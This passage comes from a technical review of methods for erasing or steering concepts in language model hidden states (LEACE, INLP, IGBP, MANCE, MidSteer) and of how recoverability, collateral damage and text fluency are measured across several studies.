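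### Erasing a narrower concept

Part of speech is an extreme case, since it applies to every word. *LEACE* calls for tests on much narrower concepts. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used LEACE to erase information about whether an upcoming verb is singular or plural ("walks" or "walk"). The method deleted one direction from the hidden state that GPT-2 or Llama 2 uses to predict the next word.

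They measured the effect from the model's own word probabilities instead of training a probe. Erasure is the share of information about the concept that disappears, and stability is the share of the rest of the information about the next word that survives. To keep correlations from distorting these measures, they paired the part of each hidden state that the projection keeps with concept components taken from other texts.

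The edit removed 78% of the information about verb number in GPT-2 and 76% in Llama 2. Stability was 1.00 and 1.05, so there was no measurable collateral damage. Erasing sentiment did more damage. When the models continued restaurant reviews from a phrase such as "The food was", deleting one direction removed about three quarters of the information about whether the next adjective would be positive or negative, but it also removed 40% of the other information about the next word in GPT-2 and 19% in Llama 2. The number of deleted directions therefore doesn't reliably predict the damage.

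### Syntax in translation and parsing

In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) used scrubbing with LEACE to study how a model handles sentence structures absent from its training data. They trained a small transformer from scratch, with three layers to process the input and three to generate the output. One version translated English into Japanese, and another converted English sentences into logical formulas (semantic parsing).

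In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". In the test sentences, they described other nouns, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat". Both versions of the model were almost perfect on familiar structures. When the phrase described the indirect object, translation was 47.0% accurate and parsing 55.3%. The researchers then searched for a subnetwork, a subset of the model's weights that does better with the rest switched off. They found one for each task that scored over 91%.

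They erased two broad concepts from these subnetworks: where phrases begin and end, and the grammatical relations between words. Accuracy fell almost to zero, except when they erased grammatical relations from the translation model. Accuracy here is the share of outputs with every word correct, so an output with one wrong word scores the same as nonsense.

To check whether erasing syntax also damaged information about word meanings, Kumon and Yanaka trained a linear classifier to translate the content words of each sentence one by one, a task that requires no syntax. They counted a sentence as correct only if every content word was right. In the full translation model, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 88.8% after they erased phrase boundaries and to 90.0% after they erased grammatical relations. The largest drop in any subnetwork was from 88.0% to 81.2%, so information about word meanings had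 mostly survived. But they trained the classifier on the scrubbed states, so it could adapt to them, while the layers that produce the output could not. The test would therefore not detect the kind of damage that made Pythia's loss higher than that of predicting from token frequencies alone.

Erasing narrower concepts gives better evidence that the output layers still worked. When Kumon and Yanaka scrubbed only the boundaries of phrases attached to indirect objects, accuracy on the same sentences fell much less than after the broad erasure. They conclude that the subnetwork partly relies on a shortcut that doesn't use this structure.

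Scrubbing improved the output in one case. The parsing subnetwork was right only 12.4% of the time on sentences where a prepositional phrase attaches to the subject, such as "The friend in the room broke a cup". Erasing the boundaries of phrases attached to direct objects raised its accuracy considerably. The subnetwork had probably learned to expect such phrases after direct objects, and the erased information had been reinforcing the error. This improvement would be very unlikely if editing every layer had badly disrupted the frozen network.

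In a final experiment, Kumon and Yanaka compared two models after the same erasure, which makes collateral damage easier to rule out. They trained a new model with additional sentences in which relative clauses described indirect objects, as a hint that other phrases could do so too. Accuracy on the unfamiliar sentences rose by about 40%. But when they erased the structure of phrases attached to indirect objects from both models, the new one did only slightly better than the old one. Most of the improvement must have depended on the erased structure, unless the erasure happened to do more unrelated damage to the new model.

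## Can the concept be recovered afterwards?

To test whether an erasure worked, researchers train a new probe on the edited hidden states, as INLP does after each round. A harder test uses a nonlinear probe, such as a neural network, which can draw curved boundaries. Leakage is the amount by which the new probe beats a constant guess on unseen texts.

A probe that recovers the concept after projection proves that information about it remains, but a failed probe is much weaker evidence that the information is gone, since a larger probe or more training data might have found it.

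### Four points with equal class means

In a simple example with four equally common hidden states, texts about men are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and texts about women are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This pattern is called exclusive or (XOR), because the class depends on whether the two signs match. Both classes average (0, 0), so gender is already linearly guarded, and LEACE, SAL and mean projection leave the points unchanged.

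But the product x₁x₂ is 1 for every man and −1 for every woman. A neural network can separate the two groups without multiplying, using two units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. One unit receives x₁ + x₂ and the other receives −(x₁ + x₂), so their outputs sum to 2 for men and 0 for women. The feed-forward blocks of a transformer contain units of this kind, so a model's later layers could do the same.

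The classes here differ in covariance: the two numbers rise and fall together among men but move in opposite directions among women. A projection can remove this difference too, but only if it deletes the right direction, which can't be determined from the class means. Deleting (1, 1) moves both men to (0, 0) and leaves both women in place, so a probe can still separate the genders by their distance from the centre. Deleting x₂ leaves each gender with one point at 1 and one at −1, so no probe can separate them.

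Gender can also be recovered from real word vectors after erasure. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, erased gender from GloVe and then trained a linear and a nonlinear classifier to predict it. After INLP, the linear classifier was 55.0% accurate and the nonlinear one 94.4%. After R-LACE, the figures were 53.8% and 92.5%. Kernelized concept erasure, the nonlinear extension of R-LACE, did no better, at 60.0% and 96.2%.

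### One linear classifier after another

Two linear classifiers in sequence can also recover a linearly erased concept. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* studies this case, in which the first classifier makes predictions from the edited states and the second is used to infer the concept from those predictions.

Suppose the first classifier sorts the four points into four professions, scoring each profession by the dot product of the hidden state with one of the points. At (1, 1), the scores are 2, −2, 0 and 0, so the classifier picks the profession matched to (1, 1). Each of the other points also gets its own profession. The second classifier can then predict gender perfectly by learning which two professions contain men and which two contain women. Both classifiers compute weighted sums, but picking the highest score is a nonlinear step, and that step makes gender recoverable.

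The paper proves that the concept can't be recovered this way when the first classifier has only two classes and certain other assumptions hold. It also constructs cases with more classes where the concept can be recovered. If the other assumptions fail, even a two-class classifier can reveal the concept. For example, a classifier that separates (1, 1) from everyone else picks out only men, so knowing its output raises the accuracy of guessing gender from 50% to 75%. So an employer that erases gender from its embeddings and then trains a job classifier on them can't assume that the classifier's decisions are unrelated to gender.

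### Erasing whether an answer is correct

Sometimes even an ordinary linear probe can recover the concept, because the method didn't fully erase it. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to erase the difference between correct and incorrect answers to questions about common misconceptions. They gave each model a question with an answer filled in and trained a logistic regression, a standard linear probe, on the hidden state of the last token. They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

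| Model | Before erasure | After R-LACE | After 32 rounds of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

As with GloVe and the biographies, R-LACE erased the concept by deleting one direction, while INLP deleted 32 and left much of the signal in place. Overfitting may be part of the reason. In GPT-2, the first INLP probe ranked its training examples perfectly, but probes on new questions reached only 0.77. The first probe's direction must therefore have partly reflected chance patterns in the training data, and deleting such a direction removes little of the concept.

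This experiment does not show whether a nonlinear probe could recover correctness after R-LACE, but there is some reason to expect that it would find little. Before any erasure, Cho and colleagues compared the linear probe with several classifiers with curved boundaries, and all of them scored within 0.02 of it. Unlike the four points above, the two classes seem to differ mainly in their means. Their covariances also differ slightly, since a classifier that models each class's covariance separately scored 0.921 on Qwen2 7B, compared with 0.910 for logistic regression.

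A change of dataset is probably a bigger threat to the erasure. Probes trained on the misconception questions scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on another dataset, HaluEval, while a probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, so a projection fitted to the first dataset would presumably leave correctness easy to read in the second.

### Output after removing a language direction

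We can also test for recovery by generating text with the edited model. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) looked for the direction that separates two languages at each layer of Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama 3.2 1B. He computed the principal components of hidden states from 20,000 pairs of translated sentences and chose the component on which the two languages differed most. He then removed that component from one layer at a time while the model responded to a prompt.

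When Qwen received Chinese prompts, 89.0% of the characters it wrote were Chinese. Removing the direction at an early or middle layer did not change this share. Removing it at the last layer lowered the share to 17.6%, and the output shifted strongly towards English. In Llama, removing the direction at the last layer lowered the share from 93.4% to 26%. Suppression was less complete for Spanish, which shares a script with English.

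Srivastav concludes that the models encode language redundantly, in several directions. Chinese survived removal at the last layer, which supports this because no later layer could have restored it. Removal at earlier layers had no effect, which could be due to redundancy or to later layers recovering the language from the prompt, which was still in Chinese, much as BERT's later layers restored part of speech.

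The edit was also not a full linear erasure. Linear guardedness requires deleting the difference between the two languages' means, and a principal component that separates the languages well may not point along that difference. A linear probe might therefore have detected the language right after the edit. The experiment shows that removing one plausible language direction is not enough, but it leaves open whether applying LEACE at every layer would be enough.

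### IGBP: moving each state to the boundary

Iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), the method that Iskander and colleagues propose, replaces INLP's linear probe with a small neural network. The network gives each hidden state x a score f(x), which is positive for one class and negative for the other. IGBP then moves the state towards the boundary, where the score is zero:

x − f(x)∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

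Here ∇f(x) is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. The step is exactly the INLP projection if f is linear. If f is curved, the gradient's direction differs from one hidden state to the next, and a single step usually lands only near the boundary. IGBP therefore trains a new network on the edited states and repeats the step.

This can go wrong on the four points. Suppose the network has learned f(x) = x₁x₂. At (1, 1) the score is 1 and the gradient is (1, 1), so the formula gives (0.5, 0.5). The other three points also move halfway to the centre. The pattern is now half the size but otherwise unchanged, so a new network separates the classes as easily as before. With probes of this form, further rounds would keep shrinking the pattern towards zero, destroying everything else in the hidden states along with gender. Deleting x₂ would have removed gender in one step and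 kept x₁.

IGBP did much better on GloVe than this example suggests, lowering the curved classifier's accuracy to 69.9%, compared with more than 92% for every other method. That is still well above the 50% that guessing would give for two equally common classes. The correlation between the vectors' similarities and human ratings fell only from 0.400 to 0.387, about the same as after INLP or R-LACE. Iskander and colleagues also report a minimal effect on the accuracy of classifiers trained for other tasks.

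### Obliviator and MANCE

Akbari and colleagues introduced a method called Obliviator in 2025. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, describe it as a loop with two steps:

1. Train an encoder that makes the vectors as statistically independent of the concept as possible while keeping information relevant to a task.
2. Compute a large set of nonlinear features from the encoded vectors, and delete the directions among those features that best predict the concept.

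The resulting vectors may have a different number of dimensions from the originals. A classifier can be trained on them, but the rest of the language model can't use them as hidden states.

MANCE, the method that Avitan and colleagues propose, keeps the original dimensions. It rests on the hypothesis that natural hidden states fill only a small, curved region of the space, called a manifold, and that an edit does less damage if it stays there. Each round has four steps:

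1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept, or reuse the last one. MANCE trains a new network every eight rounds.
2. For each hidden state, find its nearest neighbours among the original, unedited states, and compute the main directions in which those neighbours vary.
3. Take the gradient of the network's score and keep only the part that lies along those directions, giving more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more.
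4. Subtract a multiple of the hidden state's component along the result. The multiple is as large as possible without moving the state further than a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbours.

A multiple of 1 is an ordinary projection, which sets the component to zero. The average multiple in the language experiments was about 29, so the typical edit went far past zero.

Two variants begin with simpler erasures. MANCE+ first applies LEACE, which equalises the class means. MANCE++ also deletes the two directions along which the classes' covariances differ most, a step called CovMatch that addresses the XOR problem. On the four points, CovMatch would delete both dimensions and leave nothing, but a hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so losing two more does little damage.

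Avitan and colleagues tested these methods on hidden states from the middle layers of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased three concepts from each model, for 39 combinations in total, and measured the damage to a related concept. The related concept was profession for gender, helpfulness for the safety of a response, and the person's preferred answer for sycophancy.

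They fixed a limit on how much accuracy the related concept could lose, and reported each method's strongest erasure within that limit. The table gives the average leakage to a new neural network, in percentage points. "At chance" counts the combinations in which the network's accuracy was within half a point of always guessing the most common label, out of those in which the method stayed within the limit.

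| Method | Leakage, limit of 1 point | At chance | Leakage, limit of 5 points | At chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 7 of 38 | 13.7 | 8 of 39 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 4 of 37 | 9.4 | 4 of 38 |
| LEACE + CovMatch | 9.6 | 12 of 30 | 8.9 | 16 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 13 of 35 | 1.8 | 24 of 39 |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 | 23 of 38 | 0.7 | 29 of 39 |
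| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |

LEACE did almost no harm to the related concepts, but a neural network could still easily recover the erased ones. Deleting two more directions with CovMatch halved the leakage, so a good part of what LEACE leaves behind must be a difference in covariance. CovMatch also did more damage than LEACE, exceeding the one-point limit in 9 of the 39 combinations.

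Removing gender, which is closely related to profession, reduced accuracy the most. When profession accuracy could fall by at most one point, MANCE++ reduced the accuracy of predicting gender to chance in 3 of the 13 models. With a limit of five points, it did so in 12. Obliviator did not reach chance for gender in any model at either limit.

The experiment favours the newer methods, partly because Avitan and colleagues chose the best edit from each iterative method's series using the same test data on which they reported the results. LEACE makes only one edit, so it could not benefit from this choice. The figures for Obliviator are uncertain, because the paper reports in one place that Obliviator stayed within the one-point limit in all 39 combinations and in another that it did so in only 13.

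The evidence that the manifold matters is also weaker than it looks. Avitan and colleagues compared MANCE++ with a version that follows the full gradient, which leaked 6 to 10 points. But that version used the same multiple, 29.31, for every hidden state, whereas MANCE limits the size of each move separately. With a fixed multiple, a state with a large component along the gradient moves very far, so some of the extra damage may come from the missing limit on distance.

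MANCE is also slow. Erasing gender took about eight minutes on a fast graphics processor, compared with a few seconds for LEACE, because in every round MANCE searches for each hidden state's neighbours and recomputes their main directions. Avitan and colleagues tested it only with probes on stored hidden states, so its effect on perplexity or fluency is unknown.

### Is complete nonlinear erasure possible?

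*LEACE* conjectures that erasing a concept so that no nonlinear adversary can recover it is intractable. Replacing every hidden state with the same vector would erase the concept completely, but it would also erase all the other information. To hide the concept from every probe while keeping other information, the edited states of every class would need the same distribution, including the same mean, covariance and any other statistic that a probe could compute. We can check this by eye with four points, but in the MANCE experiments the hidden states had up to 5,376 dimensions and each eraser had 7,200 training texts, far too few to rule out every possible difference.

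So far, each nonlinear method has protected best against the kind of probe it was built to defeat. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* found that protection against one nonlinear classifier did not carry over to others, and Iskander and colleagues note that it failed even against a classifier of the same type with different settings. IGBP trains against neural networks, and a different kind of classifier still recovered gender from GloVe 69.9% of the time. MANCE++ has the best results, but it trains against small neural networks and was also tested with one. Avitan and colleagues say their results are measurements under a fixed probe and do not guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable.

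These results show that removing a concept can defeat one realistic adversary with little loss of performance when the concept is not closely tied to the information worth keeping. They don't refute the conjecture, which concerns every possible adversary.

### Readable does not mean used

A model may make little use of a concept that a probe can read, as Elazar and colleagues found with the starts of phrases. The fall in AUC after R-LACE therefore shows only that a probe depended on the correctness direction. Cho and colleagues tested whether Qwen2 7B used the direction by adding it to the model's hidden states while it answered questions. The error rate was 61% when they pushed the model strongly towards incorrect answers and 52% when they pushed it equally strongly towards correct ones. Random directions had almost no effect.

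A direction can also be readable and influence the output, but in a way researchers did not expect. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Early in training, Pythia 160M favored the repeated name and was right only 31.7% of the time when choosing between the two names.

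When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the hidden states at the second "John" with random vectors of the same length, the model on average preferred the correct name, so some information there was contributing to the mistake. They had also used a linear probe to find a direction that separates repeated names from new ones. Subtracting this direction lowered accuracy to 29.0%, and subtracting four times as much lowered it to 23.0%, whereas accuracy should have risen if the direction caused the mistake. Subtracting random directions, or one fitted to shuffled labels, made little difference.

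The probe's success was weak evidence because they fitted it to the same 300 prompts they used to test the edit. In a space with 768 dimensions, a linear probe can usually separate a few hundred points perfectly, whatever their labels. But removing the direction did more harm than removing the controls, so it was not just noise. The model seems to have been using it, and on balance it helped the correct answer. The mistake came at least partly from attention heads that copied the repeated name. Replacing the output of 21 of these heads with their average output on sentences without a repeated name made the model favour the correct name more.

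## Judging the generated text: projection, steering, prompting and fine-tuning

The concept scrubbing experiments in *LEACE* scored the edited models on human-written text. When a model writes its own text, each word it generates becomes part of its input, so a word that the edit made slightly more likely may become more likely again once it appears. Experiments on generated text need to measure both how well an edit controls the concept and how well the output reads.

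### Mixing edited and original predictions

Paul Pu Liang and colleagues adapted INLP to text generation in 2021, in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*. Their method, autoregressive INLP, projects the final hidden state before each new token and computes the next-token probabilities from the result. It then mixes these with the probabilities from the unedited state. If α is the weight on the edited prediction, the mixture is

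p(token) = α × p_edited(token) + (1 − α) × p_original(token).

Suppose that after "The nurse said that" the original model gives "she" a probability of 60% and "he" 10%, and the projected model gives each 35%. With α = 0.5, the mixture gives "she" 47.5% and "he" 22.5%. "She" is now about twice as likely as "he", instead of six times as likely.

The mixture also limits how much the edit can increase the loss. No token's probability can fall below 1 − α times its original value, so the loss on a token can rise by at most log₂(1/(1 − α)) bits. This limit is 1 bit for α = 0.5 and 3.3 bits for α = 0.9, and there is no limit for α = 1. But the same floor applies to the tokens that the edit is meant to suppress, so an offensive word with an original probability of 10% keeps at least 5% when α = 0.5. The choice of α is therefore a trade-off between reducing bias and preserving language quality. Liang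 and colleagues reported that their method reduced bias while retaining the context that a model needs to write well.

### Erasing a topic from chat models

Gaintseva and colleagues tested projection on full answers from chat models. They tried to erase "horse" or "dog" from Llama 2 7B and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They then gave the models about 80 kinds of request, such as "Write a short story about a horse", ten times each. A judging model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored each answer's relevance to horses from 0 to 10. To check whether the edit affected other topics, they made the same requests about motorcycles, cows, pigs, dogs and legislators.

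They edited the output of every attention block and added a strength setting, β, to the LEACE formula:

x − βW⁺PW(x − E[X])

With β = 1, this is ordinary LEACE. They compared it with the simpler steering formula h − β(s·h)s, which is an orthogonal projection without a mean correction when β = 1. The table gives the scores after each edit for horses. "Others" is the average relevance score for the five other topics, each judged on its own requests.

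| Model | β | Steering formula: horses | Steering formula: others | LEACE: horses | LEACE: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | no edit | 8.6 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| | 1 | 8.6 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| | 2 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| | 4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | no edit | 8.7 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| | 1 | 8.6 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| | 2 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
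| | 3 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| | 4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 8.2 |

Ordinary projection hardly changed what the models wrote about. One likely reason is that the edits were made to the attention outputs. The word "horse" enters the model in the request, and the hidden state can carry it from layer to layer without passing through those outputs. Concept scrubbing prevents this by editing the whole input to each transformer block.

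The models stopped writing about horses only at higher strengths, where the edit no longer erases the concept. The edit multiplies the concept's component by 1 − β, which is 0 for β = 1 but −2 for β = 3. Multiplying by −2 is reversible, so a newly trained linear probe could predict the concept from the edited vectors as well as before. At β = 3, the edit suppresses the topic by reversing the component and doubling its size.

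The side effects varied widely between models. In Llama 2, LEACE with β = 3 nearly eliminated horses from the answers but also lowered the average score for other topics to 4.0, which means many answers about cows or legislators must have drifted off the subject. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the same strength lowered the horse score to 0.6 and left the other topics almost untouched. Dogs were harder to suppress in that model, with a score of 7.8 at β = 3. Lowering the dog score to 0.6 took β = 5, which reduced the average for the other topics to 6.3.

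The steering formula was worse than LEACE in both models at every strength that had much effect. A likely reason is that it doesn't correct for the mean, so it shifts every vector, and the shift grows with β.

Gaintseva and colleagues also measured how closely the edited answers resembled the originals, using BERTScore, which compares two texts through BERT's hidden states. In Llama 2, the scores were about 0.9 after edits that changed almost nothing and still about 0.76 when every topic had disappeared, so a score of 0.76 is much worse than it sounds. Neither BERTScore nor the relevance score measures fluency. If a model's answers about five unrelated topics all score zero for relevance, the model has probably stopped writing sensibly, but it could be writing fluently about something else.

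### Replacing one concept with another

Gaintseva and colleagues designed their own method, MidSteer, mainly to replace one concept with another. For a source such as "horse" and a target such as "motorcycle", it looks for the smallest edit, in mean squared distance, that satisfies

Cov(edited states, source label) = Cov(original states, target label).

The edited states then vary with "horse" the way the original states varied with "motorcycle". If the target label is constant, the covariance on the right is zero and MidSteer reduces to LEACE.

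The simpler way to replace a concept is LEACE with a β of 2 or more, which reverses the difference between the two classes. But when used to turn horses into motorcycles, it also turns motorcycles into horses. On requests about motorcycles, Llama 2's relevance score for motorcycles fell from 9.7 to 3.4 with β = 3, while its score for horses rose from 0.0 to 5.3. With MidSteer at the same strength, requests about motorcycles still scored 9.8 for motorcycles, and requests about horses scored 9.5 for motorcycles and 0.1 for horses. These scores come from a second judging model, GPT-4o-mini, which ranked the methods in the same order as the first.

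MidSteer also needed a strength above β = 1, the value that should in theory complete the replacement. At β = 1, the horse score on horse requests was still 9.7. At β = 5, some motorcycles appeared in answers about cows, and the relevance of the cow answers fell from 9.8 to 7.8.

The published samples remain grammatical, but their content can be odd. When Qwen 2.5 14B was asked for a story about a horse, the version steered with MidSteer described a plain on which "there thrived a community of motorcycles and cars". The edit had replaced the animals but kept a story suited to animals. A judge checking only for the concept or for correct grammar would miss this mismatch.

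In a second experiment, Gaintseva and colleagues tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness. Chat models often refuse a direct request for toxic text, so they gave the models toxic sentence openings to continue. A classifier scored toxicity, and another model scored helpfulness.

| Edit | Llama 2 7B: toxicity | Llama 2 7B: helpfulness | Qwen 2.5 14B: toxicity | Qwen 2.5 14B: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
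| None | 0.371 | 0.117 | 0.265 | 0.081 |
| LEACE, β = 1 | 0.374 | 0.117 | 0.275 | 0.081 |
| LEACE, β = 5 | 0.346 | 0.116 | 0.244 | 0.081 |
| Steering formula, β = 5 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 0.239 | 0.031 |
| MidSteer, β = 5 | 0.281 | 0.117 | 0.256 | 0.081 |

In Llama 2, MidSteer reduced toxicity by about a quarter without lowering helpfulness. Gaintseva and colleagues present this as evidence of a better trade-off, but in Qwen 2.5, LEACE with β = 5 did slightly better. The scores also moved up and down between neighbouring strengths. MidSteer's toxicity score in Llama 2 rose from 0.309 at β = 3 to 0.330 at β = 4, then fell to 0.281 at β = 5, so small differences in the table may be noise.

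The steering formula gave Qwen 2.5 its lowest toxicity score but also cut its helpfulness by more than half. Toxicity classifiers usually rate nonsense as non-toxic, so a low score is an improvement only if the text is still worth reading.

### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning compared

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest comparison of output quality. It covers both adding concepts to a model's output and removing toxicity from it. The researchers used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and SmolLM3, with 3 billion. They tested each model in its base version, trained only to continue text, and its instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests.

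They compared prompting and fine-tuning with three kinds of steering:

- Inference-time intervention (ITI) trains a linear classifier to separate texts that have the desired property from texts that lack it. It uses the boundary to choose a fixed vector, which it adds to the attention outputs at the last token.
- Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages the differences between the vectors for pairs of texts and adds the result to the attention outputs at each generated token. The average equals the difference between the two groups' means, so CAA adds a multiple of the direction that mean projection would delete.
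- Linear AcT fits a linear map that moves the distribution of vectors for one group of texts close to that of the other. It edits all tokens at the model's normalisation layers.

Macocco and colleagues tried to add 60 everyday concepts, such as "carrot", "teacher" and "golf". For each concept, they generated 400 sentences with another model. They used these sentences to fine-tune the models and to fit the steering methods, with sentences about the other concepts as the contrast. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The prompts were instructions such as "You are an expert of carrots".

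Each model then wrote responses of up to 100 tokens to short requests that did not mention the concept, such as "Tell a story". Each combination of model, method and concept produced 1,000 responses. A large judging model, OLMo 2 32B, scored each response 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, fluency and following the request.

When steering made the base models write about the concept, their responses became much less fluent and followed the request less well. Prompting and fine-tuning did better on both the concept and fluency. Of the steering methods, CAA had the best balance. Repetition was part of the problem with steering. When Macocco and colleagues used Linear AcT to steer SmolLM3 towards carrots, it repeatedly wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot".

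Steering probably reduces fluency because most steering keeps pushing after the concept has appeared. Once the model has written "carrot", adding a fixed vector still favours carrots at the next tokens. In the earlier example where gender lay along (1, 0), subtracting the fixed vector (3, 0) turns the male state (3, 1) into the neutral state (0, 1), but it also turns a neutral state into (−3, 1), which is female. Projecting out the gender direction leaves the neutral state unchanged. The fluency losses from steering are therefore weak evidence about the fluency losses from projection.

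### Instruction-tuned models

Steering barely worked on the instruction-tuned models. Their responses were mostly indistinguishable from those of the unsteered versions: they were fluent and followed the request but did not reflect the concept. Steering was also less effective on larger Qwen models. Macocco and colleagues suggest that larger models may have stronger biases that are harder to change.

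The experiments of Gaintseva and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models can be steered if the edit is strong enough. All of their language models were instruction-tuned, and edits with β = 1 barely affected them either, but edits with β = 3 changed the topic of most answers. Macocco and colleagues recommend searching for the best strength when using ITI or Linear AcT. Stronger steering might have worked on their instruction-tuned models too, perhaps with the same loss of fluency as in the base models.

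### Removing toxicity

For the removal task, Macocco and colleagues used prompts written to provoke toxic responses. They fitted the steering methods on 356 highly toxic texts and 379 harmless ones. Training on harmless texts alone would not teach a model how to respond to a toxic prompt, so for fine-tuning they used 455 examples of a toxic opening with a harmless continuation. For prompting, they placed one of ten instructions before the toxic text, for example to complete it respectfully.

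The ranking reversed, with all three steering methods removing toxicity better than prompting or fine-tuning, often by a wide margin. Steering had some effect even on the instruction-tuned models, though less than on the base models.

One possible reason for the reversal is that naming a concept in a prompt can be enough to introduce it, and a prompt that forbids a concept often has to name it. Several of the ten instructions list racism, sexism or toxicity among the things to avoid, while others ask only for kindness or politeness. Comparing the two groups would show whether naming the unwanted content weakens the prompt.

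Macocco and colleagues tried to remove only one concept, toxicity, and did not test INLP, LEACE or any other projection that erases a concept. They averaged the reported fluency scores over the 60 concepts they added, so these scores do not show how fluent the models remained after steering removed toxicity. The judging model's own safeguards often prevented it from scoring how well a response followed a toxic request.

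This gap matters because any harmless text gets a good toxicity score, even a response that repeats "carrot" a hundred times. Fluency scores for the same responses would show whether steering removed toxicity while keeping the text good, or scored better partly by damaging the output.

### AxBench and the problem with a single score

AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues released in 2025, had found that prompting and fine-tuning add concepts more successfully than several steering methods, including those based on sparse autoencoders. Macocco and colleagues confirm this for newer steering methods, but their toxicity results show that the same ranking does not hold for removing concepts.

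AxBench also uses a judging model to score the concept, fluency and instruction following, but it combines the three scores into one average that is zero whenever any of them is zero. A response that endlessly repeats "carrot" might score 2 for the concept and 0 for fluency, while one that answers the request well but never mentions carrots might score 0 for the concept and 2 for fluency. Both would get a combined score of zero, although the first edit was too strong and the second too weak. Macocco and colleagues report the scores separately, so readers can tell these failures apart.

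### Which measure tracks fluency

Scores from a judging model are useful only if people would give similar ones. Macocco and colleagues scored about 1,200 of the responses themselves, without knowing which model or method had produced them. They measured agreement by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa was 0.78 for the presence of a concept and 0.62 for fluency. It was 0.86 for toxicity, which they rated on a separate set of 200 responses. They gave the same fluency score as the judging model about 85% of the time.

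Agreement on instruction following was lower, at 0.46. The judging model often gave full marks to responses that only elaborated on the request, while the human raters usually gave them one point. For instance, a model asked to "Explain a belief" might define the word "belief".

Macocco and colleagues then compared the judging model's scores with measures that take less compute, using the average for each of 48 combinations of model and method. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the combinations in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Fluency had a correlation of 0 with perplexity and 0.81 with the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words.

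Five of their sample texts show why perplexity failed. A word count of each text gives the ratios in the last column.

| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A statement about London's financial district and population | 14.41 | 1.00 |
| A sentence about a rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.47 | 0.90 |
| Two plain sentences about the carrot plant and vitamin A | 5.15 | 0.58 |
| "Carrots are carrot", six times | 4.29 | 0.17 |
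| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.86 |

The repetitive text has the lowest perplexity because each repetition makes the next one easier to predict. The question about the carrot is grammatical but has the highest perplexity, since "carrot" is a surprising word in that position and a short text offers little context. Fine-tuning often raised perplexity in the same way, without making the text worse. For example, when Macocco and colleagues asked a model fine-tuned on socks to describe a sound, it wrote of "the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer".

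This criticism applies only to using perplexity to judge generated text. Macocco and colleagues used an unedited model, OLMo 2 13B, to measure the perplexity of text that the edited models had written. *LEACE* measured how well edited models predicted text written by people. A model that gives most of its probability to "carrot" will predict human text badly, so its loss will rise. The correlation of 0 therefore doesn't undermine the results on concept scrubbing, although a higher loss on human text doesn't show how the model's own writing will sound.

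The type-token ratio also has weaknesses. A list of random words with no repeats would score a perfect 1. Longer texts tend to have lower ratios because common words recur, and the fluent instruction-tuned models often wrote shorter responses, which may account for part of the correlation. The judging model's instructions list repetition as an example of poor fluency, so the two measures should agree to some extent. The correlation also comes from the experiments on adding concepts, where repetition was the main failure. Removing a concept might instead make text vague or ungrammatical, which the ratio could miss. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio will be sensitive enough for better methods whose effects on fluency are subtler.

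Measures of the concept itself that take little compute worked better. The similarity between a response and the concept's name, measured by an embedding model, had a correlation of 0.97 with the judging model's score. On the removal task, a toxicity classifier reached a correlation of 0.96. The similarity among a method's responses was also a good predictor of success at adding a concept. Some of this similarity is unavoidable, since a thousand responses about carrots must have something in common, but some of it came from models repeating the concept's name. Scoring the fluency of each response separately would not reveal this loss of variety across responses.

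### Switching off sparse autoencoder features

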